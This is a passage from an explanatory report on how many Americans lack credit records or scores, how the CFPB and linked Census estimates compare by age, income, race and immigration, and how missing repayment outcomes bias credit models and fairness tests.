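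Bakker and colleagues, who looked for individual people in a credit bureau's files instead of comparing totals, found that 9 percent of those in their Census data had no credit record at age 30, and 8 percent had none at 35. Both figures are about three times the CFPB's 2.7 percent for all adults. The difference is surprising because the CFPB's figure includes 18- and 19-year-olds, who have had little time to acquire a record, so one would expect a smaller share of 30-year-olds to lack one.

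Bakker and colleagues think the likely reason is that some credit records belong to people who are not in the Census data, such as people who have moved abroad. Suppose a town has 100 adults, and 95 of them have a credit record. Three former residents now live in other countries, but their records still show their old addresses. Subtracting all 98 records from the 100 adults gives two invisible adults, when the true number is five. The CFPB removes records that show a foreign address, but that doesn't help if the credit bureau never learned that the person had left. Looking up each resident individually avoids the problem because a former resident's record isn't counted in place of a current resident's missing one.

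The linked data cover only people with Social Security numbers whom the Census Bureau could match to its other files. People without a Social Security number, including some immigrants, are probably more likely than others to lack a credit record, so leaving them out would make the estimated share of adults with no record too low.

Other features of the data may make the 9 percent figure too high. It covers people who appeared in either the 2000 or the 2010 Census. Bakker and colleagues found that only 4 percent of 30-year-olds in the 2010 Census had no record. One possible explanation is that some people who appeared only in the 2000 Census had left the country before they turned 30, and so would be missing from the bureau's files for a reason that has little to do with access to credit.

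The CFPB's 2.7 percent is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, but no single number from the linked data can replace it. If 4 percent of all adults had no record, that would be about 10 million people, while 9 percent would be about 23 million, close to the figure the CFPB has withdrawn. Both percentages might not hold at other ages.

The total of 32 million may be more dependable than the unscored and invisible counts that make it up. When people move abroad and stop using American credit, their records eventually go stale, so the CFPB counts them as unscored. Removing those records would lower the unscored count and raise the invisible count by the same amount, so the total would not change. Removing the records of emigrants who still use an American card would change the total, because those records would still have a score.

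### Totals that count something else

Several other figures that look like separate estimates measure different things or repeat the CFPB's work. Experian's *New CFPB study highlights need for more inclusive credit data* (2017) describes more than 45 million Americans as "credit invisible". That is the 2015 total of people with no record and people with no score. The CFPB applied the term only to the 26 million with no record, and the correction has since lowered that number to 13.5 million.

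*Financial Inclusion and Access to Credit*, a report by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman for Experian, also takes its figures on credit-invisible people from the CFPB, so its agreement with the 2015 study is not independent support. Any description of "the credit invisible" based on the original count includes more than 12 million people who had a credit record.

Companies that sell scores often advertise how many additional people their model can score. That number can't be compared directly with the CFPB's 32 million, or subtracted from it to find how many people would still have no score. It includes only people with existing records, so it omits everyone like Kayla. It also depends on which older model the company chooses for comparison, since a stricter one leaves more people to count as newly scored.

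The CFPB's count of unscored people also depends on a model. The count uses one commercial score with fairly strict requirements, which Brevoort and colleagues considered typical of the scores lenders relied on. The result is very different with a more permissive score, VantageScore 4.0. Bakker and colleagues report that 94 percent of people in the 2010 Census had a VantageScore 4.0 score by age 30, only about two percentage points fewer than had a credit record.

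Fragments can inflate a company's total further. Suppose a collection agency reports an unpaid phone bill under a misspelled name, and the bureau puts it in a separate file. VantageScore 4.0 can score a file that contains only a collection. A company that counts files would count this one as a newly scoreable consumer, even though the person who owes the bill may already have a score on their main file.

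In the old CFPB sample, Brevoort and colleagues would have counted about 28 million unscored people in 2010, instead of 19 million, if they had kept all the records they discarded as likely fragments. They complained that VantageScore had published estimates of people with limited credit histories in 2015 without explaining how it derived them or how it handled fragments.

### Whether a newer count exists

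Kikoff, a company that sells credit-building products, still used the CFPB's figures for December 2020 in *About 32 million Americans have no credit score*, published on November 30, 2026.

Part of the delay comes from the method, because Kambara could identify fragments in the 2020 records only by checking which had disappeared by December 2024. A count for December 2021 was therefore not possible until after December 2025, and one for 2022 will not be possible until the end of 2026. Kambara suggested that the CFPB might update the estimate more than once a decade, because it now uses the Census Bureau's annual population estimates, and said the agency intended to examine how the changes differed between groups and places.

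The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *The Market for Credit Building* uses more recent data, combining Census figures with a 5 percent sample of Equifax records that runs to the end of 2025. It estimates how many people could benefit from products that help customers build a credit history. This population differs from the CFPB's because it includes people who have low scores, have missed payments or have used up most of their credit limits.

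## Whether missing credit history follows income and race

If adults without credit histories were a random sample of the population, their absence would make a lending model's training data smaller but leave each group in its proper proportion. Two sources of evidence on whether they are a random sample seem to conflict. According to the CFPB's figures for 2010, adults in the poorest neighborhoods were eight times as likely to have no credit record as adults in the richest, and Black and Hispanic adults were more than one and a half times as likely as white adults. The Census data that Bakker and colleagues linked to credit files show differences between groups of only a few percentage points.

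The two sources nearly agree, though, on who has a credit record among Black and white adults of the same age. They differ more on Hispanic adults and on who has a credit score.

### Age, neighborhood income and race in 2010

Whether someone has a credit record depends more on age than on anything else. Brevoort and colleagues estimated that 65 percent of 18- and 19-year-olds had no credit record in December 2010, and that another 19 percent had a record but no score. Kayla, at 19, is therefore typical of her age group. The share without a record dropped to 20 percent for people in their early twenties and 9 percent for those in their late twenties. It then stayed between 5 and 8 percent until age 60, and reached 18 percent among people aged 75 and over. About 10 million of the 26 million adults then thought to have no record were under 25.

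Figures from a single date can't show why the share rises again in old age. Some older people may have stopped borrowing, and others may have done most of their borrowing when lenders reported fewer accounts.

Credit records contain no information about income, so Brevoort and colleagues used neighborhood income instead. They compared the median household income of each census tract, a small area that usually holds a few thousand people, with that of the surrounding metropolitan area or county. They counted tracts below half the area's median as low-income and tracts at 120 percent or more as upper-income.

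| Adults in 2010, as published in 2015 | No credit record (%) | Record but no score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income tracts | 28.9 | 16.3 |
| Moderate-income tracts | 17.6 | 12.3 |
| Middle-income tracts | 11.0 | 7.9 |
| Upper-income tracts | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Black | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Hispanic | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| Asian | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| White | 9.4 | 6.7 |

(People often quote 15 percent for the unscored share in low-income tracts, which is the number in the study's summary. The detailed figures add up to 16.3.)

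The published numbers imply that about 13 million adults, or one in 18, live in low-income tracts as the study defines them. Because so few people live there, these tracts accounted for only 3.7 million of the people without a record, compared with 11.2 million in middle-income tracts. Most people without a record were white, because most adults were. A lender or agency that looked for people without a record only in poor or minority neighborhoods would miss most of them.

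The difference between a high share and a large number applies to places too. A CFPB policy report (2016) listed small urban areas by the percentage of adults with no credit record or no score, but large metropolitan areas by the number of such adults.

### What else the neighborhoods had in common

Poor neighborhoods differ from rich ones in many ways besides income. In their 2016 article, Brevoort and colleagues tried to separate these differences with regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with one characteristic while holding the others fixed. They ran one for each of 13 age groups, in the form

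*y* = *R*β + *S*γ + *L*δ + county effect + error

Here *y* is the percentage of a tract's residents in that age group who have limited credit history, meaning no record or no score. *R* describes the tract's racial mix and the share of its residents born abroad, *S* describes its income and education, and *L* describes its living arrangements. With the county effect, the regression compares tracts within the same county, so differences between places such as Texas and Vermont cannot explain the results.

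Tracts with larger Black or Hispanic populations had more people with limited credit history even after these adjustments. So did tracts where many adults had not finished high school, especially among middle-aged residents. Low neighborhood income was associated with limited credit history only from age 30 onward. That makes sense if most people start without a record whatever their background, and those with money acquire one sooner.

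The results for immigrants depended on citizenship. At most ages, limited credit history was more common where noncitizens made up a larger share of the population. It was less common where foreign-born citizens made up a larger share, which surprised Brevoort and colleagues. One possible explanation is that immigrants usually have to live in the country for years before they can become citizens, and by then they may have built a credit record.

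Limited credit history also varied with living arrangements. Among younger adults, it was more common in tracts where many households consisted of unrelated people and less common where many consisted of married couples. It was also more common in tracts with many prisoners. In tracts with college dormitories or military housing, it was more common among the young and less common among the old, while in tracts with nursing homes it was more common among the old. These institutions house too few people to explain much of the national total.

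The prison result may be partly due to mismatched addresses. The Census counts a prisoner at the prison, but the credit bureau may still have his home address. If so, subtracting credit records from residents overstates the number of people without records in the prison's tract by one and understates it in his home tract by one. These errors cancel out in the national total.

### How the CFPB estimated race

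Credit records don't include race either, and Brevoort and colleagues at the CFPB could not sort tracts by race as they had by income, because most tracts are racially mixed. They instead assumed that within a tract and age group, everyone was equally likely to lack a record. If an age group in a tract was 15 percent Black and 100 of its members had no record, they counted 15 of the 100 as Black. They added up these estimates across the country without observing the race of anyone who lacked a record.

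An invented example shows how far this can go wrong. Suppose two tracts, North and South, each have 1,000 residents in their early thirties. North has 800 Black and 200 white residents, and 150 residents have no credit record. South has 200 Black and 800 white residents, and 50 residents have no record. The CFPB's method counts North's 150 as 120 Black and 30 white people, and South's 50 as 10 Black and 40 white people. It therefore estimates that 130 of the 1,000 Black residents (13 percent) and 70 of the 1,000 white residents (7 percent) have no record.

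| People without a record | North, Black | North, white | South, Black | South, white | Black rate | White rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the CFPB's assumption | 120 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 13% | 7% |
| If there is really no gap | 80 | 70 | 20 | 30 | 10% | 10% |
| If the gap is really larger | 144 | 6 | 36 | 14 | 18% | 2% |

All three rows have 150 people without a record in North and 50 in South, so the researchers could not use their data to tell the rows apart. The middle row might be true if many of North's white residents had just arrived from Poland, like Tomasz, and had not yet opened an account. The last row might be true if Black residents of both tracts had found it equally hard to get a first card.

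Brevoort and colleagues expected their method to understate the racial gap. They reasoned that if credit records are scarcer in tracts with more Black and Hispanic residents, they are probably also scarcer for Black and Hispanic residents within each tract. That is plausible, but records could instead be scarce in those tracts because of something all the residents share, such as low income or a lack of nearby lenders willing to serve them, in which case there might be no racial gap within a tract. They also noted that the 2010 Census missed about 2 percent of Black residents and 1.5 percent of Hispanic residents while slightly overcounting white residents. This would make the estimated gap too small, because people the Census missed can't be counted as lacking a record.

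The figures for individual tracts are also extremely noisy. Each record in the CFPB's sample stood for 48 people. A tract with 240 residents of a given age should have about five of them in the sample, and one more or fewer changes the estimated share without a record by 20 percentage points. In the 2016 article, the estimated share averages 11 percent, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 49 points. Shares between 0 and 100 percent with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 31 points, so many tracts must have had estimates below zero, meaning more estimated records than residents. Chance errors like these mostly cancel out in a national total, but address errors don't if they are more common in some kinds of neighborhood than in others.

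### What the 2025 correction does to these figures

All the figures by age, income and race come from the sample that the CFPB later found to be missing many records. Kambara and Luce (2025) revised the estimated national share without a record in 2010 from 11.0 to 5.8 percent but gave no new figures for any group. The CFPB does not appear to have published any by December 2026, so the 2010 group percentages appear to be its latest, and on average they are almost twice as high as they should be.

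The error probably did not affect every group equally, because the sample lacked the records of people with only closed accounts, who are probably older on average. Ruth, whose accounts are all closed, would have been counted among the 18 percent of people aged 75 and over without a record. The same omission may explain the study's finding that stale records were rarer among old people than among middle-aged people.

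Collections are more common among Black adults and people from poor families. If the old sample left out many records containing only a collection, it would have overstated how many people in these groups had no record and understated how many had a record without a score. Correcting the first table would then narrow the racial gap in the share with no record and widen the gap in the share with an unscored record. But restoring the records of older people with closed accounts could lower the share with no record more among white adults than among Black adults, since older Americans are disproportionately white. The published totals don't show which effect is larger.

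### Looking people up one by one

Bakker and colleagues identified people without credit files directly, without the subtraction or the assumption about tracts. The Census Bureau and a credit bureau agreed in advance on a list of Social Security numbers that amounted to a random 1 percent of people who had such numbers and appeared in the 2000 or 2010 Census. A computer procedure scrambled the numbers so that the researchers could match the two datasets without seeing whose records they were. Because both bureaus used the same list, anyone with no match in the credit data had no file at the credit bureau.

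The researchers took each person's race from Census forms, as reported by that person or someone in their household. To study family background, they used tax returns to link people to the parents who had claimed them as dependents, and averaged the parents' income over the years when the child was 13 to 17.

By age 30, 94 percent of Black adults and 93 percent of people whose parents were in the poorest fifth had a credit file, compared with 91 percent of the whole sample. But the 91 percent may be too low, since some people in the sample had probably left the country. The 96 percent for 30-year-olds in the 2010 Census is probably a better comparison, and it puts Black adults slightly below average.

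In a July 2025 draft of the study, Bakker and colleagues report that 97 percent of white 35-year-olds had a credit file in 2020, as did 96 percent of Asian, 95 percent of Black and Hispanic, and 92 percent of American Indian and Alaska Native 35-year-olds. The share was 93 percent for people from the poorest fifth of families and 98 percent for people from the richest fifth. Parents' education made almost no difference. At 25, 93.9 percent of people whose parents had not finished high school had a file, compared with 94.1 percent of those with a parent who had a bachelor's degree.

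Bakker and colleagues describe these differences as small, and in percentage points they are, but the relative differences are larger. If 7 percent of people from the poorest families and 2 percent of those from the richest have no file, the poorest group is roughly three times as likely to lack one. The figures are 5 percent for Black adults and 3 percent for white adults, so, allowing for rounding, Black adults could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.2 times as likely to have no file. Because the gaps in percentage points are small, missing files can't explain much of the inequality in access to credit, as Bakker and colleagues argue. But because people from poor families are more likely to have no file, a program for people without files would still reach a disproportionate number of them.

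### Whom the linked data leave out

The study leaves out people without a Social Security number and anyone who arrived after the 2010 Census. A 30-year-old in the 2020 figures must have been in the country by about age 20, so someone like Tomasz, who came ten months ago, could not be in the sample.

The Census Bureau also could not link everyone it had counted. It uses details such as name, address and date of birth to assign people anonymous identifiers, which Bakker and colleagues needed to find each person's other records. According to figures they cite for the 2010 Census, the Bureau assigned identifiers to 92 percent of white people, 88 percent of Black and Asian people, 87 percent of American Indians and Alaska Natives, and 80 percent of Hispanic people. They consider these differences too small to change the estimated share of people with a credit file by much.

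That depends on how many of the unlinked people have files. If 30 percent of them have none, which is only a guess, combining that figure with the rates at 35 would raise the share without a file from 3 to about 5 percent for white adults, from 5 to 8 percent for Black adults, and from 5 to 10 percent for Hispanic adults. The gap between Black and white adults would hardly change, but the gap between Hispanic and white adults would more than double, so the claim is safer for Black adults than for Hispanic adults.

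An unpaid phone bill can create a credit file for someone who has never had a loan. By age 30, 73 percent of Black adults and 36 percent of white adults had fallen at least 90 days behind on a payment, most often for a household bill that had gone to a collector. If many Black adults had a file only because of such a bill, equal shares of Black and white adults with files would hide unequal access to credit.

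Black 30-year-olds had an average of 10 credit accounts on file, compared with 11 for white 30-year-olds, so files with no credit account are probably not typical. But they could still be more common in one group. If nine people have 11 accounts each and the tenth has only a collection, the average is still about 10. Bakker and colleagues don't report what share of each group's files contain no credit account.

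Finally, the study used files from only one bureau, so it would count a person as having no file if their only loan came from a small lender that reports to a different bureau. The CFPB's count has the same limitation, so this can't explain why the two differ.

### Comparing people of the same age

The CFPB's headline figures for race cover all adults, while Bakker and colleagues emphasize people aged 30 and 35. The CFPB study also gives figures by age, which allow a closer comparison.

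| Percentage with no credit record | Brevoort and colleagues: 2010, ages 30–34 | Same study: 2010, ages 35–39 | Bakker and colleagues: 2020, age 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.3 | 6.7 | 3 |
| Black | 6.7 | 8.4 | 5 |
| Hispanic | 11.4 | 11.3 | 5 |
| Asian | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4 |

The gap between Black and white adults is similar in the two sources. It is 3.4 percentage points in the CFPB's younger age group, 1.7 in its older one, and 2 in the linked data. The apparent conflict came mostly from comparing the whole adult population with people in their thirties.

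This agreement may be partly luck. The CFPB's figures come from the faulty sample, and they vary between age groups in ways that borrowing habits could not explain. The share of all adults without a record is 5.5 percent at ages 30 to 34, 7.6 percent at 35 to 39, and 5.1 percent at 40 to 44. Still, the figures for white and Black adults rise and fall in much the same way, so the gap between them varies less than either group's figure.

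The gap in the CFPB's figures is wider later in life. Among people aged 65 to 69, 14.8 percent of Black adults and 7.3 percent of white adults had no record. Bakker and colleagues describe the share of Black and Hispanic adults with a file as leveling off only slightly below the share of white adults in middle age. They chart these shares by age but give exact percentages by race only for 30- and 35-year-olds. Older Black adults may really have been much more likely than older white adults to have no record, or the CFPB's sample may have left out more of their records.

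For Hispanic adults, the CFPB's rate is more than twice the rate in the linked data. The correction and the passage of ten years must explain part of the difference, but they also apply to Black adults, for whom the two rates are much closer. The most likely additional reason is that the CFPB compared credit records with everyone in the Census, including immigrants without a Social Security number, while the linked data exclude those immigrants. If so, both figures could be roughly right for the people they cover.

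The figures for income are harder to reconcile. The CFPB found that 29 percent of adults in low-income tracts had no record, and even half that would be twice the 7 percent that Bakker and colleagues found for people from the poorest families. But the CFPB used the income of the neighborhood where a person lives now, while Bakker and colleagues used the income of the parents who raised them, and many people who grew up poor live in middle-income neighborhoods as adults. Low-income tracts also contain only about a twentieth of all adults, while the poorest families in the other study make up a fifth of all families, so the tracts represent more extreme poverty. The tracts also include students, recent immigrants and the very old, who often have no record for reasons other than being poor.

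### A wider gap in who has a score

The two studies differ more on the racial gap in who has a credit score. Among people aged 35 to 39 in 2010, Brevoort and colleagues found that 85 percent of white adults and 77 percent of Black adults had a score, a gap of 8 percentage points. Among 35-year-olds in 2020, Bakker and colleagues found that 96 percent of white adults and 93 percent of Black adults had one, a gap of 3 points.

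Different scoring rules probably explain much of this. The CFPB used a conventional score, while Bakker and colleagues used the more permissive VantageScore 4.0. A Black adult whose only recent entry is an unpaid electricity bill would have no score in the first study and a low score in the second. The second study's later date also matters, because the share of all adults with a conventional score rose in the ten years between the two.

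The rule therefore affects which people are in a model developer's data. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents in their early thirties, of whom 150 are Black and 850 are white. At the CFPB's 2010 rates for that age group, about 115 of the Black residents and 741 of the white residents would have a conventional score. Black residents would make up 15 percent of the town but 13.5 percent of a sample that included only people with scores. At the rates in the linked data, they would make up 14.6 percent of the sample. Both shortfalls are small. A bigger concern is that the Black residents left out may differ from those who remain, which we can't determine from their numbers alone.

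### When immigrants enter the credit system

Immigrants start without an American credit record whatever their income or race, so studying them can show how quickly people without a credit history build one. Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins (2025), in *Immigration and Credit in America*, followed about 6 million people born between 1975 and 1987 through TransUnion's files. Until 2011, the government issued Social Security numbers in a known order, so the first five digits show roughly when a person received one. People born in the US usually get a number in childhood, so the researchers treated anyone who got one between the ages of 21 and 29 as an immigrant who had arrived at about that age.

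These immigrants first appeared in the credit files at an average age of 25.2, compared with 19.9 for everyone else. Each additional year before receiving a number delayed a person's first record by about nine months. They then caught up quickly. Among people who received a number at 22, only 30 percent had a credit score that year, but more than 80 percent had one by 26. By that measure, Tomasz's situation is common and short-lived.

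This fits the CFPB's regressions, in which noncitizens were associated with more limited credit history and foreign-born citizens with less limited history. It also suggests that immigration could produce part of the differences by race, because a group with many recent arrivals will have more people without records at any given time, even if each of them gets one within a few years.

But the study can't show how many immigrants never get a credit record, because it included only people who had a Social Security number and a credit report by 2011. Cookson and colleagues note that this excludes unauthorized immigrants and anyone who stays entirely outside the formal credit system. They also did not study people who arrived in childhood or after age 30. Their finding that nearly everyone had a score by 40 therefore applies only to people who had already entered the credit system.

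A 2021 Federal Reserve research note found that 30 percent of the people in a large credit panel had entered it after turning 30, although the most common ages of entry were 18, 19 and 20. In the linked Census data, by contrast, the share of people with a credit file hardly rises after 30, reaching only 93 percent at age 50. People who immigrated in their thirties or later could explain part of the difference, since they would appear in the credit panel but often not in the Census sample.

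### Whether histories differ in length

Two groups can be equally likely to have a credit file and still differ in how much history it contains. Immigrants clearly have shorter histories than other people of the same age, but the evidence for a difference between Black and white adults is weaker. Bakker and colleagues found that Black and white adults had similar numbers of accounts at age 30. They also tested how much of the gap in credit scores between Black and white people in their twenties would disappear if both groups had the same kind of start. Adjusting for authorized-user accounts, such as a parent's credit card, removed 12 percent of the gap. Adjusting for the type and age of a person's first account then removed only 1 percent of what remained.

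The result shows that differences in how and when people started borrowing contribute little to the gap in credit scores between young Black and white adults. Having a parent with good credit contributes more, because a parent's card can add years of on-time payments to a young person's credit history, even though the young person did not make them. The result does not prove that the two groups' credit histories are equally long.

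These findings are compatible with Blattner and Nelson's evidence that minority mortgage applicants have less informative records. Two people can each have ten accounts opened at the same ages, but a model would have more to learn from a record with a mortgage and several active cards than from one with mostly small loans and closed accounts.

### Data that could settle the question

Bakker and colleagues have data on the number and age of each person's accounts, along with race and family income. They could report how many people in each racial and income group have a file with no credit account, and could probably approximate FICO's rules to estimate how many would have a conventional score. That would show how much of the difference between the two studies comes from their definitions.

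The CFPB could repeat its 2010 breakdowns with the better sample and add new ones for 2020. Figures by age would be valuable because credit records usually include a year of birth. Figures by race would still depend on the assumption about tracts unless the agency linked its records to individual Census responses.

Immigrants without Social Security numbers are the hardest group to measure. Some file taxes with an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number, which the government issues to people who can't get a Social Security number, and some use one to get credit. A study that looked for these taxpayers in all three bureaus' files would cover many of the people Bakker and colleagues had to leave out. It would still miss people who neither file taxes nor answer the Census, who are probably among the least likely to have a credit record.

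## What a model can learn when repayment was never observed

A developer who brings people with limited credit history into the data still has to find out whether they repaid. Brevoort and colleagues tested how often that was possible. They took the CFPB's sample of credit records from December 2010, returned to the same records two years later, and checked who had an account on which a default could have appeared, which Ruth did not. For everyone who had one, they noted whether the person had fallen 90 or more days behind on any debt.

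### How many outcomes there were

Nearly nine in ten people with a credit score had an observed repayment outcome, compared with about one in five people whose records were too sparse to score and about one in eight people with stale records.

| Adults in December 2010 | Number (millions) | Had an outcome (%) | Delinquent, among those with an outcome (%) | Possible rate if everyone had had an account (%) |
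|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | 188.7 | 89.5 | 12.2 | 11 to 21 |
| Scored, thin file only | 8.1 | 72.9 | 6.3 | 5 to 32 |
| Unscored, insufficient history | 9.9 | 21.8 | 22.4 | 5 to 83 |
| Unscored, stale history | 9.6 | 12.3 | 26.0 | 3 to 91 |

The last column follows from the two before it. The lower figure assumes that everyone without an outcome would have paid on time, and the higher one assumes that they would all have fallen behind. Both are unlikely, but the credit files don't rule out either. The two figures are only ten points apart for people with scores, but for people with stale records, the files are consistent with almost any delinquency rate.

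People with no record in 2010 were harder to test. Most of the new files that appeared by 2012 were probably fragments, and Brevoort and colleagues did not yet have the later data they needed to remove them, so they instead looked for records in their 2010 sample that had not existed two years earlier. They found 156,269 among 4.3 million. Only 11,738 of these (7.5 percent) had an outcome for 2009 and 2010, and 17.8 percent of those were delinquent. The 11,738 records would represent about half a million people in the whole population.

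A developer who relied on this group could only assign the same 17.8 percent risk to everybody without a record, including Kayla.

Developers could observe repayment for about 169 million people with credit scores, 2.2 million with insufficient history, 1.2 million with stale history and half a million with no credit record. The last three groups, people with limited credit history, made up about 19 percent of adults but only about 2 percent of the adults whose repayment developers could observe.

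Even the CFPB's sample of one in 48 credit records contained about 45,000 insufficient and 25,000 stale records with repayment outcomes, which is enough to fit a formula. It is harder to tell whether these people resemble the much larger number who have similar records but no outcome.

Brevoort and colleagues point out that delinquency rates above 20 percent, like those for stale records, correspond to an average score below 600, so most newly scored people would probably count as poor risks. VantageScore, by contrast, gives a large majority of dormant files a middling score or better. Its scores may be too generous, or the years after the financial crisis may have been unusually bad. Or people who return to borrowing after a long gap may need money more than people like Ruth, who don't return. In that case, the 26 percent rate would be accurate for the people who had an account but far too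 high for the rest.

These results come from a sample that Kambara later found was missing many unscored records. Most of the missing records contained only collections or closed accounts, so few of them probably had an outcome. If none did, the share of unscored people with an outcome would fall from 17 percent to about 11 percent. If the missing records had outcomes as often as other unscored records, people with limited history would make up about 3 percent of everyone with an outcome instead of 2 percent.

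The result for new records is less certain because a student whose only debts in 2008 were deferred loans would have been missing from the sample, and might have appeared as a "new" borrower by 2010. Kambara did not repeat the test with the better data.

### The probability a model learns and the one a lender needs

A model trained on borrowers estimates

P(default | predictors, received a loan)

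The lender has to decide about everyone who applies, so it needs

P(default | predictors)

The difference between the two depends on people who have the same predictors but did not receive a loan. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, a paper on evaluating models with missing outcomes, uses three quantities that make the difference easy to calculate. For people with a given set of predictors, π is the share whose outcome is observed, *p*₁ is their default rate, and *p*₀ is the rate at which the others would have defaulted. Then

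P(default | predictors) = π*p*₁ + (1 − π)*p*₀

The model learns *p*₁, so its error is

*p*₁ − P(default | predictors) = (1 − π)(*p*₁ − *p*₀)

The error is the share of people without an outcome multiplied by the difference in default rates between people with and without one. If the rates differ by 10 percentage points and 90 percent of people have an outcome, as among people with scores, the prediction is off by 1 percentage point. If only 12 percent have an outcome, as among people with stale records, it is off by almost 9.

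The model can underestimate or overestimate the default rate. Suppose borrowers are safer than other people with the same stale records, as Brevoort and colleagues fear. If 10 percent of the borrowers default and 20 percent of the others would have defaulted on a loan, the true rate for the whole group is about 19 percent, and a lender that relies on the model will lose more money than it expects. Now suppose the people who borrowed were those most in need of cash. If 26 percent of them defaulted and only 10 percent of the others would have, the true rate is about 12 percent, and the lender will refuse many people who would have repaid.

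The two probabilities are equal if *p*₁ and *p*₀ are equal, a condition that statisticians call *missing at random*. As with reject inference, this condition fails if loan officers considered something that was never recorded in the data. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, point out that applicants can also cause it to fail. If the most creditworthy applicants take better offers elsewhere, the lender never sees them repay, and its remaining borrowers make the group look riskier than it is.

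A developer also needs *overlap*, meaning that at least some people with each set of predictors received a loan. If nobody with a given set of predictors received one, *p*₁ does not exist for that group, and the model's predictions for them are based on people with different predictors. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that when both conditions hold, a researcher can work out which combinations of accuracy and fairness are achievable for a whole population.

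Collecting more data of the same kind does not substitute for these conditions. Mansouri simulated populations with hidden outcomes and estimated the average size of a model's worst errors, on a scale from 0 to 1. The range of possible answers was 0.61 wide with 1,000 records and 0.15 wide with 100,000. More such records could not have narrowed it below about 0.09, because the hidden outcomes caused that much of the uncertainty.

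Some conclusions are safe even without the conditions. Suppose a bank lent to 90 of every 100 similar applicants and 80 percent of the borrowers repaid. At least 72 of the 100 would repay, whatever the other ten would have done, so approving the whole group produces fewer mistakes than refusing it. Liu and colleagues use this reasoning to look for a model that, whatever the missing outcomes are, is more accurate for two groups without widening the gap between their approval rates. It can't settle whether to lend to people with stale records, because too few of them have a recorded outcome.

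### Which people and which loans

The formula does not specify who belongs in the group without outcomes. Brevoort and colleagues excluded people who did not want credit, since a new model is unlikely to make them start borrowing. For a lender that cares only about future applicants, Tomasz, who was refused, therefore matters more than Ruth, who did not apply. But Ruth might apply if her car broke down, and the lender would then have to rely on a score based on data from people who had borrowed.

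Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, argue that a model's evaluators should at least consider everyone the lender will use it on. Even that group may be too narrow. They give the example of an employer known for rejecting women. Few women apply, so the employer may treat its applicants equally and still discriminate. A lender known for turning away people without credit histories could look fair in the same way.

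Default also depends on the loan. Fawkes and colleagues note that the interest rate affects whether a borrower can repay, and Brevoort and colleagues expect people with limited history to pay more for credit. If all the people with limited history in the data had expensive loans, a model could overstate such borrowers' risk on a cheaper loan.

### Applicants below the cutoff at LendingClub

Mansouri assembled 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Of these, 53,367 led to loans with a known result. LendingClub required a FICO score of at least 660 that year, and made no loans on the 180,903 applications with a lower score or the 23,097 with no score on file. The company therefore had no comparable borrowers, and so no overlap, for more than half of the applications.

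The cutoff itself is consistent with the missing-at-random condition, because LendingClub based these refusals on information in the file. But the condition doesn't help here, because it justifies applying borrowers' outcomes to refused applicants with the same predictors, and no borrowers had the same predictors as these applicants.

A model will still produce a prediction for these applicants. For someone with a score of 600, it extends whatever pattern it found among borrowers above 660, although risk may rise faster below the cutoff. For someone without a score, it has no pattern to extend. A common solution, which Mansouri also used, is to fill in the middle score from the training data and add a marker showing that the real one is missing. But if every borrower in the training data had a score, the data can't show how much weight the marker should have. The model may then treat a person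 with no score like a typical borrower only because the developer filled in a typical score.

The people included in a test can also affect which model looks best. Mansouri compared three models by their average squared error on the worst-predicted 5 percent of cases. One was an ordinary logistic regression, another counted every default twice, and the third used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

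| Worst 5 percent of errors | Borrowers only | All applicants (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression, defaults counted twice | 0.661 | 0.813 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.795 | 0.733 |

The model that did best on borrowers did worst on all applicants. The second column assumes that refused applicants, even those far below the cutoff, would have defaulted at the rate predicted from borrowers. Its results are therefore weak evidence that gradient boosting is the best of the three, but they show that a lender could choose a different model if it considered the applicants it refused.

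### How a fairness test can miss the people left out

*Equal opportunity* is a widely used test of fairness. A lender passes if, in each group, it approves the same share of the people who would repay. The result depends on which people the tester includes.

Two hypothetical groups, A and B, each have 1,000 creditworthy applicants. In group A, 90 percent have a credit score, compared with 70 percent in group B. A lender refuses everyone without a score, and its model approves 90 percent of the creditworthy applicants who have one.

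| Creditworthy applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With a score | 900 | 700 |
| Approved | 810 | 630 |
| Approved, as a share of those with a score | 90% | 90% |
| Approved, as a share of all | 81% | 63% |

A creditworthy person in group A is far more likely to get a loan than one in group B, entirely because creditworthy people in group A are more likely to have a score. A test limited to people with scores therefore shows perfect equality between the groups.

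The gap between Black and white Americans is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. If creditworthy applicants had scores at the same rates as people in their late thirties in the CFPB's 2010 figures, the same lender would approve about 77 percent of creditworthy white applicants and 69 percent of creditworthy Black applicants. At the 2020 rates that Bakker and colleagues found for the more permissive VantageScore 4.0, the gap would be about 3 percentage points. It could be larger for groups with many recent immigrants.

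The example also assumes that the tester knows which applicants are creditworthy. In practice, a lender learns this only about people who received loans. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that testing equal opportunity on those people alone is useless. Everyone who received a loan was approved, so the approval rate for creditworthy people in the data is 100 percent in both groups, and the lender passes the test however unfairly it treated other applicants.

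Comparing approval rates for all applicants avoids this problem. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a lender knows whom it approved even when it doesn't know who would have repaid. Fawkes and colleagues found that comparisons of approval rates were less sensitive to flaws in the data than other common fairness measures. The comparison would reveal the gap between groups A and B if the lender counted applicants without scores. But it can't show whether the refused applicants were creditworthy, and it omits people who never applied.

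### When a correction for fairness carries over old decisions

A developer who finds unequal treatment can try to correct it by setting a different cutoff for each group. Kallus and Zhou show that this can fail if past lenders were stricter with one group than with the other.

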